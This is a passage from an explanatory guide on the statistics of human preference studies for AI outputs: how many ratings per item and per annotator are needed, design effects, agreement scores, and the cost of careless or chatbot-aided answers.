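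*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulator to categorical answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". It tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. The table shows the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result at the smallest sufficient budget. Accuracy is agreement with the most common human answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the share of people and the share of model responses giving each answer.

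| What people labelled | Accuracy | Wins | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 1 | 1 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2 | 60 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 100 | 80 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) wrote that reliable results often take more than 10 raters per item. They also wrote that it is generally better to add items when the aim is to match the majority vote and to add raters when the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

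### An average or a distance

The two sides are estimating different things. A win rate is an average, so errors on individual items cancel. In the simulations by Homan and colleagues, B is too high on some items and too low on others, so its overall average is about right. Its fault shows only in its distance from human opinion on each item. A distance can't be negative, so errors in measuring it don't cancel.

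Suppose that ratings of one comment have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about average for the toxicity data, and that B is off by 0.05. With one human rating and one rating from each model, the average distance from the human rating is 0.226 for A and 0.229 for B, and both distances are almost entirely noise. With 100 human ratings and 100 from each model, the distances are 0.023 and 0.051, so B is clearly worse. Collecting single ratings on more items would eventually show that B is worse too, but would cost far more.

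The simulators also spread B's fault over all the items, so a few items can be enough to reveal it. In the table above, the best design for total variation puts 120 ratings on each of about eight comments for toxic comments, and 240 ratings on a single tweet for job changes. A real system may do badly on only one request in twenty, and a random sample of eight requests would include none of the bad ones about two times in three. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of error or check their results by collecting new data.

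Their own illustration also makes the benefit of more ratings per item look smaller. In simulated tests fitted to the toxicity data, each with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, 70% with five and 23% with 250. On total variation, the metric that is supposed to need many ratings per item, the better model came out ahead about as often with one rating (86% of tests) as with 250 (87%), and less often with 25 (about 77%).

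A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), used real ratings instead of fitted distributions. It again found that one rating per comment was best for accuracy on the toxicity data. On 350 chatbot conversations, however, 40 ratings per conversation were best for accuracy, where *Forest vs Tree* had found one. This may be partly because a simulated study with thousands of items has to reuse the same 350 conversations many times. Also, in one version of the simulation, the same K people rate every item, so K = 1 means a single annotator for the whole study, whereas a preference study with one rating per item can have 900 annotators.

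### Is "Wins" a win rate?

In Homan and colleagues' tables, "Wins", which sounds like the number a preference study reports, also did best with 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets when B was off by at most 0.1. This fits poorly with their conclusion that Wins benefits more from additional items than from additional ratings, which would fit the case for single ratings.

The reason is that Wins changes with K. In the comments example, A is closer to the human average on 50.6% of items with one rating from each source, 62% with 25 and 82% with 100. By the sample-size formula, detecting the 50.6% share would take about 81,000 items, while detecting the 82% share would take only 26. Even with 100 ratings per item, those 26 items need only 2,600 ratings from each source, compared with about 81,000. The company's win rate, by contrast, is 55% whether one user or a hundred judge each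 request, so more ratings per request only make the estimate more precise.

Wins also involves no preferences. The models rated the same comments as the people, and nobody compared an output from A with an output from B. Homan and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted, with a different metric, to outputs that people rate directly, but they don't report testing this. If that metric were the average of the preference votes, the variance formula would apply and one rating per item would again be best.

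The company could turn its study into something like Wins by taking a majority vote on each request and counting the requests that B wins. In the example where 77% of users prefer B on half the requests and 33% on the other half, three votes on each of 300 requests would give B about 56% of the requests. The power would be 55%, compared with 72% for averaging the individual votes. With very many votes per request, B's share would fall to 50%, because most users prefer B on exactly half the requests. That share would be correct as a count of the requests B wins, but it would not show that users prefer B overall.

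### When to pay for repeated ratings

Some purposes require several ratings of the same item, such as finding the majority view on each request when users disagree. On requests where 77% of users prefer B, a single vote matches the majority view 77% of the time, the majority of three votes matches it 87% of the time, and the majority of nine votes matches it 97% of the time.

Measuring agreement also requires repeats, since a study with one rating per item cannot separate τ² from σ². But the company could repeat only some items, collecting two ratings on each of 100 requests and one on each of 700 others, again 900 judgments in all. Its power would fall only from 85% to 84%, and it could estimate ρ with a standard error of about 0.1. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels on a small sample before the main study because disagreements can expose unclear instructions.

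Detecting minority views takes many more ratings per item. If 10% of users object to an output, three random annotators will include at least one of them 27% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 annotators, and estimating how many users share the objection takes even more. For this purpose, Korn and Welty's advice to use more than 10 raters is well founded and may be too modest.

Finally, items may be scarce. With only 300 suitable prompts, one rating per prompt gives 41% power, three give 72% and ten give 91%. These figures treat the 300 prompts as a sample from a larger population of requests. If the company only wants to know which version users prefer on those 300, it can drop τ²/N from the variance, but it then can't generalize the result to other requests. With three ratings per prompt, this lowers the standard error from 0.0196 to 0.0148.

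Items may also be expensive, for example when a doctor has to write each prompt. If adding an item costs as much as c judgments, the total cost is N(c + K), and the variance for a given cost is smallest when

K = √(cσ²/τ²)

For the company, the best number of ratings per item is about 2√c, where c is the cost of an item divided by the cost of a judgment. A second rating is worth collecting when an item costs more than about half as much as a judgment. If an item costs as much as four judgments, the best number is four, and collecting only one would raise the variance by more than half for the same money. At that item cost, the best number would be two if ρ were 0.6 instead of 0.20. Requests from the assistant's own log cost almost nothing to add, so the company should collect one rating for each.

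## How many different annotators are needed

The company could collect one rating on each of 900 requests by asking 900 users for one judgment each, or by paying five people for 180 judgments each. The 85% power calculated earlier applies only to the 900 users, because a person's tastes carry over from one request to the next. Someone who likes long answers, for example, will tend to pick whichever version writes more. If B writes longer answers and four of the five annotators happen to like them, B will win easily, and it will win again if the same five people judge another 900 requests.

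Suppose each user has a personal win rate, the share of all requests on which that user would prefer B, and these rates average 55%. The more the rates differ between users, the higher the intraclass correlation between judgments by the same annotator. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that personal win rates have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.2475) = 0.111, or about 11 points. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of users prefer A on most requests, even though two judgments by one person favour the same version only 53% of the time, compared with 50.5% for judgments by two different people.

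### What 900 judgments are worth

The design effect works for annotators as it does for items. If each annotator gives M judgments, it is 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same annotator. The table assumes that ρ is 0.05 and that each judgment is on a different request. The last column shows how often the company would declare a difference where none exists if it treated the judgments as independent.

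| Annotators | Judgments each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Power | False positives if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 1.00 | 900 | 85% | 5% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.10 | 818 | 82% | 6% |
| 100 | 9 | 1.40 | 643 | 72% | 10% |
| 30 | 30 | 2.45 | 367 | 48% | 21% |
| 10 | 90 | 5.45 | 165 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 180 | 9.95 | 90 | 16% | 53% |

The bottom rows still overstate power. A sample of five people gives a poor estimate of how much people vary, so a difference must reach 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant, and the power drops to about 11%.

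As the number of judgments per annotator, M, grows, the effective sample size of A annotators approaches a limit of A/ρ. For 30 annotators the limit is 600, which gives at most 69% power however many requests they judge. Reaching 90% power at a 55% win rate takes 1,051 effective judgments, so the company needs at least 53 annotators. With 100 annotators it would need about 21 judgments from each (2,100 in all), and with 200 it would need about 7 from each (1,400 in all).

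Recruiting and training annotators also costs money. If adding an annotator costs as much as c judgments, the best number of judgments per annotator is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), by the same reasoning as for expensive items. At a correlation of ρ = 0.05, this is about nine judgments per annotator when c is 4 and 14 when c is 10.

Uneven workloads increase the design effect. Suppose ten people give 45 judgments each and 450 others give one each. Half the judgments come from people who gave 45 and half from people who gave one, so M in the formula is 23 and the design effect is 2.1. The 900 judgments from 460 annotators therefore amount to 429 effective judgments. Using the simple average of about two judgments per person would understate the design effect as 1.05.

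A small minority of Arena's voters cast a large share of the votes. Lee concluded from Arena data that differences go undetected because margins are small, not because judgments are correlated. But Lee checked only for correlation between judgments on the same prompt, not between judgments by the same voter, so the effect of the most active voters remains unknown.

### These annotators, or people like them

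A study can treat its annotators as fixed and draw conclusions only about them, or treat them as a sample and draw conclusions about the population they come from. The choice changes the standard error, even though the data are the same. With five annotators making 180 judgments each, the standard error is 1.6 points when estimating what these five prefer and 5.2 points when estimating what users prefer.

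Most of the difference comes from which users happen to be on the panel. The average personal win rate of five randomly chosen users has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is as large as the margin the company hopes to detect. About 16% of such panels would wrongly prefer A overall, and showing them more requests would only make the company more confident in that result.

Researchers can reasonably treat annotators as fixed if they state this and draw conclusions only about those annotators. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 people made between policy proposals from the 2022 Brazilian election. The researchers treated the 267 people as the whole population, tested how well smaller samples of them could represent the rest, and stated that they were not estimating the preferences of Brazilians.

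*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checked an automatic evaluator against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who judged roughly 100 pairs of answers. When neither the evaluator nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. The researchers concluded that the evaluator was a reliable stand-in for human judgment in all three languages. One person per language is too few to support that conclusion, because the study can't show whether the evaluator agrees with Korean speakers in general, for example, or just matches one Korean speaker's taste.

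### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each. One story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering and the other from a model without that training. Twenty pairs compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, another 20 compared it with GPT-5 set to reason longer, and 20 compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1.

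The rates at which the seven readers chose the reasoning model's story ranged from 36.7% to 80% of pairs, a spread of about 43 points. If all seven had had the same taste, chance would typically have produced a spread of about 17 points.

Every reader judged every pair, so two votes can be alike because they share a reader or because they share a pair. The researchers allowed for both with a mixed-effects model:

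ln(P / (1 − P)) = β + uᵢ + vₐ

P is the probability that reader a prefers the reasoning model's story in pair i. The logarithm on the left, called the log-odds, is zero when P is one half. β is the overall preference, uᵢ is how much pair i shifts it, and vₐ is how much reader a's lasting taste shifts it. The statistical model treats the pairs and readers as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much these shifts vary across pairs and across readers. Statisticians call these random effects crossed because the same readers appear in every pair.

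Readers varied more than pairs in 12 of 18 analyses, with a median variance of 0.38 for readers and 0.28 for pairs. Near an even split, a variance of 0.38 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.08, which suggests that 0.05 is not a pessimistic assumption for the company. This estimate is rough because it comes from only seven people.

Using a mixed-effects model changed the conclusions. GPT-5 with longer reasoning won 62.9% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% interval of 55% to 71%, which clearly favours GPT-5. The mixed-effects interval is 46% to 81%, which includes 50%. When the researchers resampled the pairs but kept the same seven readers, GPT-5 came out ahead at least 99.9% of the time. These seven readers did prefer its stories, but the study can't show that readers in general would.

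The researchers also recalculated the reasoning models' combined win rate, 55.2%, leaving out one reader at a time. Leaving out the reader with the 80% rate lowers it to 51.1%, which removes most of the lead. The rate never moved by more than 4.1 points, and the researchers took this as confirmation that no individual was behind the result.

For a plain win rate, the two kinds of clustering simply add up. If every item has K ratings and every annotator gives M judgments, the design effect is

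1 + (K − 1)ρ(item) + (M − 1)ρ(annotator)

Suppose the company collects three ratings on each of 300 requests from 30 annotators who give 30 judgments each. With correlations of 0.20 for requests and 0.05 for annotators, the design effect is 2.85, the effective sample size is 316 and the power is 43%. Adding requests without adding annotators reduces only part of the sampling error. At an annotator correlation of 0.08, seven readers provide at most as much information as about 88 independent judgments, however many stories they read.

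### What changes when a simulation tracks the raters

Pandita and colleagues' multi-level study examined how such clustering affects planning, using three datasets of individual ratings. In the first, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the second, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments for toxicity in batches of 20. In the third, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 texts for offensiveness. The researchers simulated studies by sampling from these datasets in three ways.

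| Scheme | How it chooses raters | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Draws K raters once, and they rate every item | Conversations |
| S2 | Draws K raters afresh for each item and ignores what else they rated | All three datasets |
| S3 | Draws batches of items, with K raters for each batch | Comments |

As in the earlier simulations, model A answered like the human raters and model B was slightly worse, this time because a fraction of its answers were random. The researchers again looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could show that A was better, and for the best K at that total.

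Tracking the raters raised both the best K and the total number of ratings needed. When 30% of B's answers were random and the measure was error against the mean human rating, the best K rose from 40 under S2 to 100 under S1 for conversations, and from 9 under S2 to 20 under S3 for comments. When the measure was accuracy, the total for comments rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, though this increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few totals (500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on). With 20% of the answers random, the best K rose less, from 80 to 100 for conversations and from 8 to 10 for comments. At that level, accuracy on the conversations did not give a significant result under S1 even with 50,000 ratings, while 25,000 were enough under S2.

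Pandita and colleagues recommend more annotators per item. But under S1, raising K from 40 to 100 also adds 60 people to the study, so the results are good evidence for using more annotators but don't show that they should all judge the same items. A preference study can recruit more people without adding ratings to any item if each person judges fewer items.

### One expert or a broad crowd

hamel.dev's advice page *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) instead recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. One person can set a consistent standard, and the team avoids arguments over conflicting labels. The page suggests that a product may be trying to do too much if five experts have to judge each interaction.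 It makes an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures.

This is sensible advice for deciding what counts as a good answer, because the company is entitled to choose who sets the standard for its product. But one annotator is nearly useless for estimating what users prefer. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, those judgments are worth at most 20 independent ones, no matter how many the person makes.

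Even when a company appoints one expert to set a standard, the choice of expert matters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two screened experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. Appointing only one of the experts would have removed this disagreement from the data, but the other would have set a different standard.

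Jha also found that when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, which happened on 2,885 items, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that expertise changes preferences, because two pairs of people from the same group would sometimes disagree too. If, on every item, 77% of people preferred one output, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite winners about 15% of the time.

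Experts and users ranked the six models in the same order, but switching from one group to the other shifted win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across models. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of at least two models on 86% of ten-model leaderboards. A company looking for a margin of 5 points therefore can't assume experts and users are interchangeable.

The gap can be much wider. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalysed machine-written summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. A crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was fairly consistent. But the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.068. Hiring more crowdworkers would have measured the crowd's view more precisely without bringing it closer to the experts'.

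When questions have right answers, testing people on a few known cases is a better way to find experts than asking them whether they are experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Local students, who were not native speakers, got 80.8% right. Native-speaking crowdworkers who said they were experts in English got 68.5%, and those who did not got 69.0%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's question about expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

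### How many annotators studies use

Most published evaluations use very few people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three. Three was also the most common number (32%), followed by two (20%). Another 23% of papers did not give a number, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

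At a correlation of 0.05, three annotators can provide at most 60 effective judgments. Detecting a preference with 90% power then requires a true win rate of about 71%, even without allowing for how poorly three people reveal the variation among users. Many of these papers may have been meant only to test whether a few careful readers saw an improvement, but a claim that "people prefer" the new system is about a population.

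Readers often can't tell which population that is. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but mentioned language proficiency for 24% and training for 19%. Papers gave less detail when annotators evaluated models than when they built datasets.

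In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hired 35 people with teaching experience to compare an AI tutor with human tutors. They split 210 pairs of dialogues into seven batches of 30 and assigned five annotators to each batch. After recruiting the first 21 people, they added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over to balance the panel. They reported that 80% of the annotators favoured the AI tutor more often than the human one for empathy. Because this figure counts each annotator once, the usual 95% confidence interval applies with a sample size of 35, and it runs from about 67% to 93%.

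Specialist panels tend to be smaller. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 people with visual design experience which of two generated images better matched a user's past likes and dislikes. Its system won more than 63% of comparisons against each rival. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, 15 people can provide up to 300 effective judgments, enough to detect a win rate of about 59%. If each expert judged many pairs, the result probably holds for similar experts. However, the experts were guessing other people's tastes, so the users themselves might have chosen differently.

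### Questions about groups

A company that wants a separate win rate for each age group, not just one average over all users, needs a full-sized sample in each group. Detecting a 55% win rate in each of three groups with 90% power takes 1,051 independent judgments per group, or 3,153 in total. If each person makes nine judgments and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, the study needs about 490 people, compared with about 160 for a single average.

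Showing that two groups differ is harder still, because both win rates are uncertain. If B's win rate is 5 points higher among younger users than among older ones, detecting the gap takes about 2,100 judgments from each group, in total four times the number needed to detect an overall win rate of 55%.

A representative sample contains very little data on small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, a sample of 900 users who give one judgment each will include about 45 of its members, enough to detect the group's preference only if the win rate is about 74% or higher. The company can recruit extra people from that group and give them less weight when it estimates the overall win rate.

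Petrova and colleagues recruited this way and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of 22 groups. The groups overlap, since one participant could take part for an age group, an ethnic group and a political group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. The groups were of similar size, so chance is unlikely to explain why the difference was about twice as large for age.

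But 28 models form 378 pairs, so each group supplied only about five to seven comparisons per pair. Petrova and colleagues therefore estimated all groups together, using a statistical model that adjusts each AI model's overall strength for the annotator's age, ethnicity and politics. This makes rankings by group possible, but it assumes that the separate adjustments can be added together. It would not capture tastes specific to young Democrats that neither young people nor Democrats share in general.

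Other recent datasets also cover many kinds of people, in different ways:

| Dataset | People | Coverage | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries, with samples of 300 each in Britain and the United States matched to the census | Rated chatbot answers in their own conversations |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 | Nationally representative samples in five countries | Chose among answers that express different values |
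| PLURAL | 2,000 | 100 people from each of 20 countries | Answered a values survey |

*PRISM-X* (2026), which reused the PRISM data, notes that the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. The survey accompanying *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had 15,000 participants, an average of 3,000 per country, which is enough to study a few large groups within each country. *PLURAL* (2026) is broad in a weaker sense, because its 2,000 respondents never saw the outputs. Language models wrote the prompts and the preferred and rejected answers from each person's survey responses. The dataset may help train models to reflect different values, but it can't show which of two outputs the respondents would have chosen.

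## Disagreement, carelessness and what agreement scores show

Two people who judge the same pair of outputs often choose differently, and researchers usually summarize this disagreement with an agreement score. The score is a poor guide to data quality when a study only needs a win rate, because attentive users can disagree on almost every request and still produce a precise estimate. Researchers nonetheless usually treat a high score as a sign of good data.

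### Three scores from one table

Suppose two users of the company's assistant judge the same 100 requests, and neither can call a tie.

| | Second user picks B | Second user picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user picks B | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| First user picks A | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which both give the same answer, here 60%. Luck accounts for much of it. Each user picks B 55% of the time, so if they voted without reading anything, they would still agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of requests. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

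κ = (0.600 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. The two users disagree on 40% of requests. Together they cast 110 votes for B and 90 for A, and two votes drawn at random from these 200 differ with probability 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199) = 0.4975:

α = 1 − 0.4000 / 0.4975 = 0.20

Alpha also works for more than two annotators, items that some annotators skipped, and graded answers, where "slightly better" versus "much better" counts as a small disagreement. Fleiss' kappa covers several annotators, and weighted kappa covers graded answers.

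All these scores become hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test cases. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, which makes kappa 0. With only one rejection, the data can't show whether the annotators would agree on which pairs to reject, so the low kappa isn't evidence of carelessness. Kappa can also be 0 when one system is far ahead. If 90% of users prefer B on every request, two users agree 82% of the time, which is the same as chance agreement.

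### Low agreement with a precise win rate

When there are two possible answers, kappa and alpha estimate the intraclass correlation between judgments on the same item, which was 0.20 in the company's case. When several people rate each item, higher agreement therefore means a larger design effect and a less precise win rate. If users split 55 to 45 on every request, they agree no more often than they would by chance, but 900 judgments give a win rate with a standard error of only 1.7 points.

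Attentive annotators with identical standards can still disagree when two outputs are almost equally good, because of the fluctuations in perceived excellence that Thurstone described. Two users agree 82% of the time on an item where 90% of users prefer the same output, 58% of the time where 70% do, and half the time where users are evenly split. Agreement therefore falls as systems get closer in quality, even with the same annotators. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found this pattern among language models acting as judges, which agreed least when comparing two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

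Ties lower exact agreement further. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar gap from the original MT-Bench study, where people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without.

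### Typical scores, and how filtering raises them

Published agreement scores vary widely. *HEART* (2026) had 15 people compare each pair of emotional-support replies, while *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three compare each pair of dementia-care dialogues. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) calculated alpha for 20 existing datasets, several of which contain preferences between generated outputs.

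| What people compared | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional-support replies | *HEART* | Fleiss' κ 0.67 |
| Dementia-care dialogues | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Fleiss' κ 0.52 |
| Chinese paintings | Zhao and colleagues | Fleiss' κ 0.37 |
| Chatbot answers (MultiPref) | Omar and colleagues | α 0.28 |
| Persuasive arguments | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | α 0.12 |
| Generated images (T2I-DPO) | Omar and colleagues | α 0.12 |
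| Generated videos | Omar and colleagues | α 0.04 |
| Synthetic speech | Omar and colleagues | α 0.01 |

In the painting study, agreement also depended on the form of the question. Zhao and colleagues' five experts agreed more when they compared pairs directly (kappa 0.37, with all five agreeing on 42.4% of pairs) than when their 1-to-5 scores were converted into comparisons of the same pairs (0.31 and 28.7%). Even in direct comparisons, the experts used ties very differently. One never called a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties matched the group's ranking less well. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from differences in how often the experts called ties.

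Much higher scores usually mean that researchers removed the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The researchers collected three to five judgments per item, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the item if those three still differed by more than two steps. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering, but filtering alone can raise agreement substantially. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three always match, so keeping three matching answers would turn noise into perfect agreement. In the earlier dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers removed annotators they distrusted and kept the three closest scores. Readers need the score before filtering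 to know how much people disagreed.

### What a threshold can justify

Omar and colleagues recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2 before testing whether a language model can replace an annotator. Their test replaces one human vote per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. When people hardly agree, agreement can't fall much, so even a poor model may pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1 but never when it was above, so the threshold is well founded for this purpose.

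An agreement threshold also makes sense when every item needs its own label, but it should apply to the combined votes. If single votes have an alpha of 0.20, the average of K votes correlates with the average of K other people's votes at 0.20K / (1 + 0.20(K − 1)), which is 0.43 for three votes and 0.80 for sixteen. Because averaging can raise agreement this much, weak agreement between single votes is not enough reason to reject a dataset.

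An agreement threshold is almost no help in judging whether a win rate is sound. If users split 55 to 45 on every request, the company's study would miss the threshold even though its result would be sound. A panel that always picked the longer answer would pass with perfect agreement, whatever the company's users prefer.

### Close outputs, different tastes, careless answers

In a simple model of honest disagreement from Narimanzadeh and colleagues, each person scores an output by adding up its features, such as accuracy, tone and length, weighted by personal taste. People with different weights can disagree even when the outputs are far apart. Disagreement can also arise when a person's scores for two outputs are closer than some cutoff, because that person can't compare them reliably. A third source is careless answers, which don't depend on the outputs.

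*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the earlier finding that over 30% of preference examples contain disagreement, also examined the causes. The researchers read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted every plausible cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the outputs, which some annotators may have missed, in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference, but they inferred the causes from the outputs and did not ask the annotators to judge again. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless click could easily be mistaken for a preference for brevity.

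*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) better tests whether disagreement depends on the items. In that study, crowdworkers coding political and other social-science texts disagreed more on texts that also divided other people or language models. Random clicking would have produced the same level of disagreement on every text.

A study can separate the three sources by building in checks:

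| Check | Close outputs | Different tastes | Careless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person judges the same pair again | Often changes | Seldom changes | Often changes |
| Pair with an obvious winner | Correct | Correct | Wrong about half the time |
| Time taken | Normal or long | Normal | Often very short |
| Agreement with other people | Low on close pairs | Low on certain kinds of request | Low everywhere |

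No single row is enough to show that an annotator is careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, a difference we would expect if people change their choices more often on close pairs. Zhao and colleagues' experts, who saw 30 pairs twice within the study, repeated their choice 78% to 93% of the time. An annotator who changes a third of their answers may therefore be paying attention but judging close pairs.

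Answers to pairs with an obvious answer are more direct evidence of attention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two texts were, included pairs of identical texts, and 46 of 48 answers gave them the highest similarity score. It also repeated ordinary pairs after a delay, with the texts in reverse order. In a preference study without ties, identical outputs have no correct answer, so a check pair needs one output that is plainly worse, for instance because it answers a different question.

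Such checks catch constant random clicking better than occasional lapses. Someone who always clicks at random passes four obvious pairs about 6% of the time, but someone who does so on one answer in five passes all four 66% of the time. Checking individuals with repeated pairs also takes many repeats per person. With 30 repeats, a rule that requires 20 matching answers would exclude about 95% of random clickers and about 3% of people who give the same answer again 80% of the time. A study that takes one judgment from each of 900 users can't check individuals this way, but it can estimate the overall share of careless answers by adding one obvious pair for each user. If 10% get it wrong, about 20% are guessing, since half of all guesses are right. The 95% interval for the share guessing is roughly 16% to 24%.

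Speed is a weaker sign of carelessness, because some people read fast and some pairs are easy. Zhao and colleagues made experts look at each pair for at least ten seconds, which prevents hasty clicks but also makes it harder to tell who would have rushed.

Researchers can ask people to explain their choices, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove that they chose carefully. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on the recruitment platform Prolific to compare chatbot answers and then justify their choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. When they missed one, their reasons were as long as genuine reasons and took as long to write. Wu sees this as evidence that people partly construct preferences while answering. It may also show that people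 forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, since they could no longer see both.

### The cost of careless answers

If a share s of judgments are random, half of those go to each version, and the win rate becomes

(1 − s)p + s/2 = ½ + (1 − s)δ

The margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − s. Because the required number of judgments depends on the square of the margin, it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². (Someone who always clicks the left-hand output has the same effect if the screen order is random.)

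| Random answers | Observed win rate | Power with 900 judgments | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 85% | 1,051 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 77% | 1,297 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 67% | 1,642 |
| 30% | 53.5% | 56% | 2,144 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 32% | 4,203 |

At 20% carelessness, the company needs 1.56 times as many judgments. Carelessness also lowers the company's kappa from 0.20 to 0.13, but outputs closer in quality could produce the same drop.

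Removing the random answers recovers only part of the lost power. If the company could identify and delete all 180, the remaining 720 judgments would give 77% power, and it would have to replace the deleted ones to get back to 85%. Showing each person one pair with an obvious answer, and removing those who get it wrong, would eliminate about half of the random clickers and raise the power to roughly 72%. Dividing the observed margin by 0.8 corrects the estimate but doesn't add power, because it also divides the standard error by 0.8.

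It is uncertain how much carelessness to expect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments (16%), but some of these were incomplete pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people who passed both attention checks agreed on only 56% of comparisons, so low agreement alone is no reason to assume that many answers are random.

### Chatbot-aided answers and automated participants

Answers from a chatbot distort the win rate more than random ones, because they pull it towards the chatbot's own preference. If 20% of the company's votes came from a chatbot that picks B only 30% of the time, B's expected win rate would be 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%, which would hide the users' preference for B. Collecting more votes from the same source would not correct this.

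Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how often online workers use AI to complete studies, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 study submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT in 1.0% of the submissions, often for only a few answers. In about half of these cases, they used it for choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for open-ended text does not screen. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. The histories leave out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, so the true rate could be higher.

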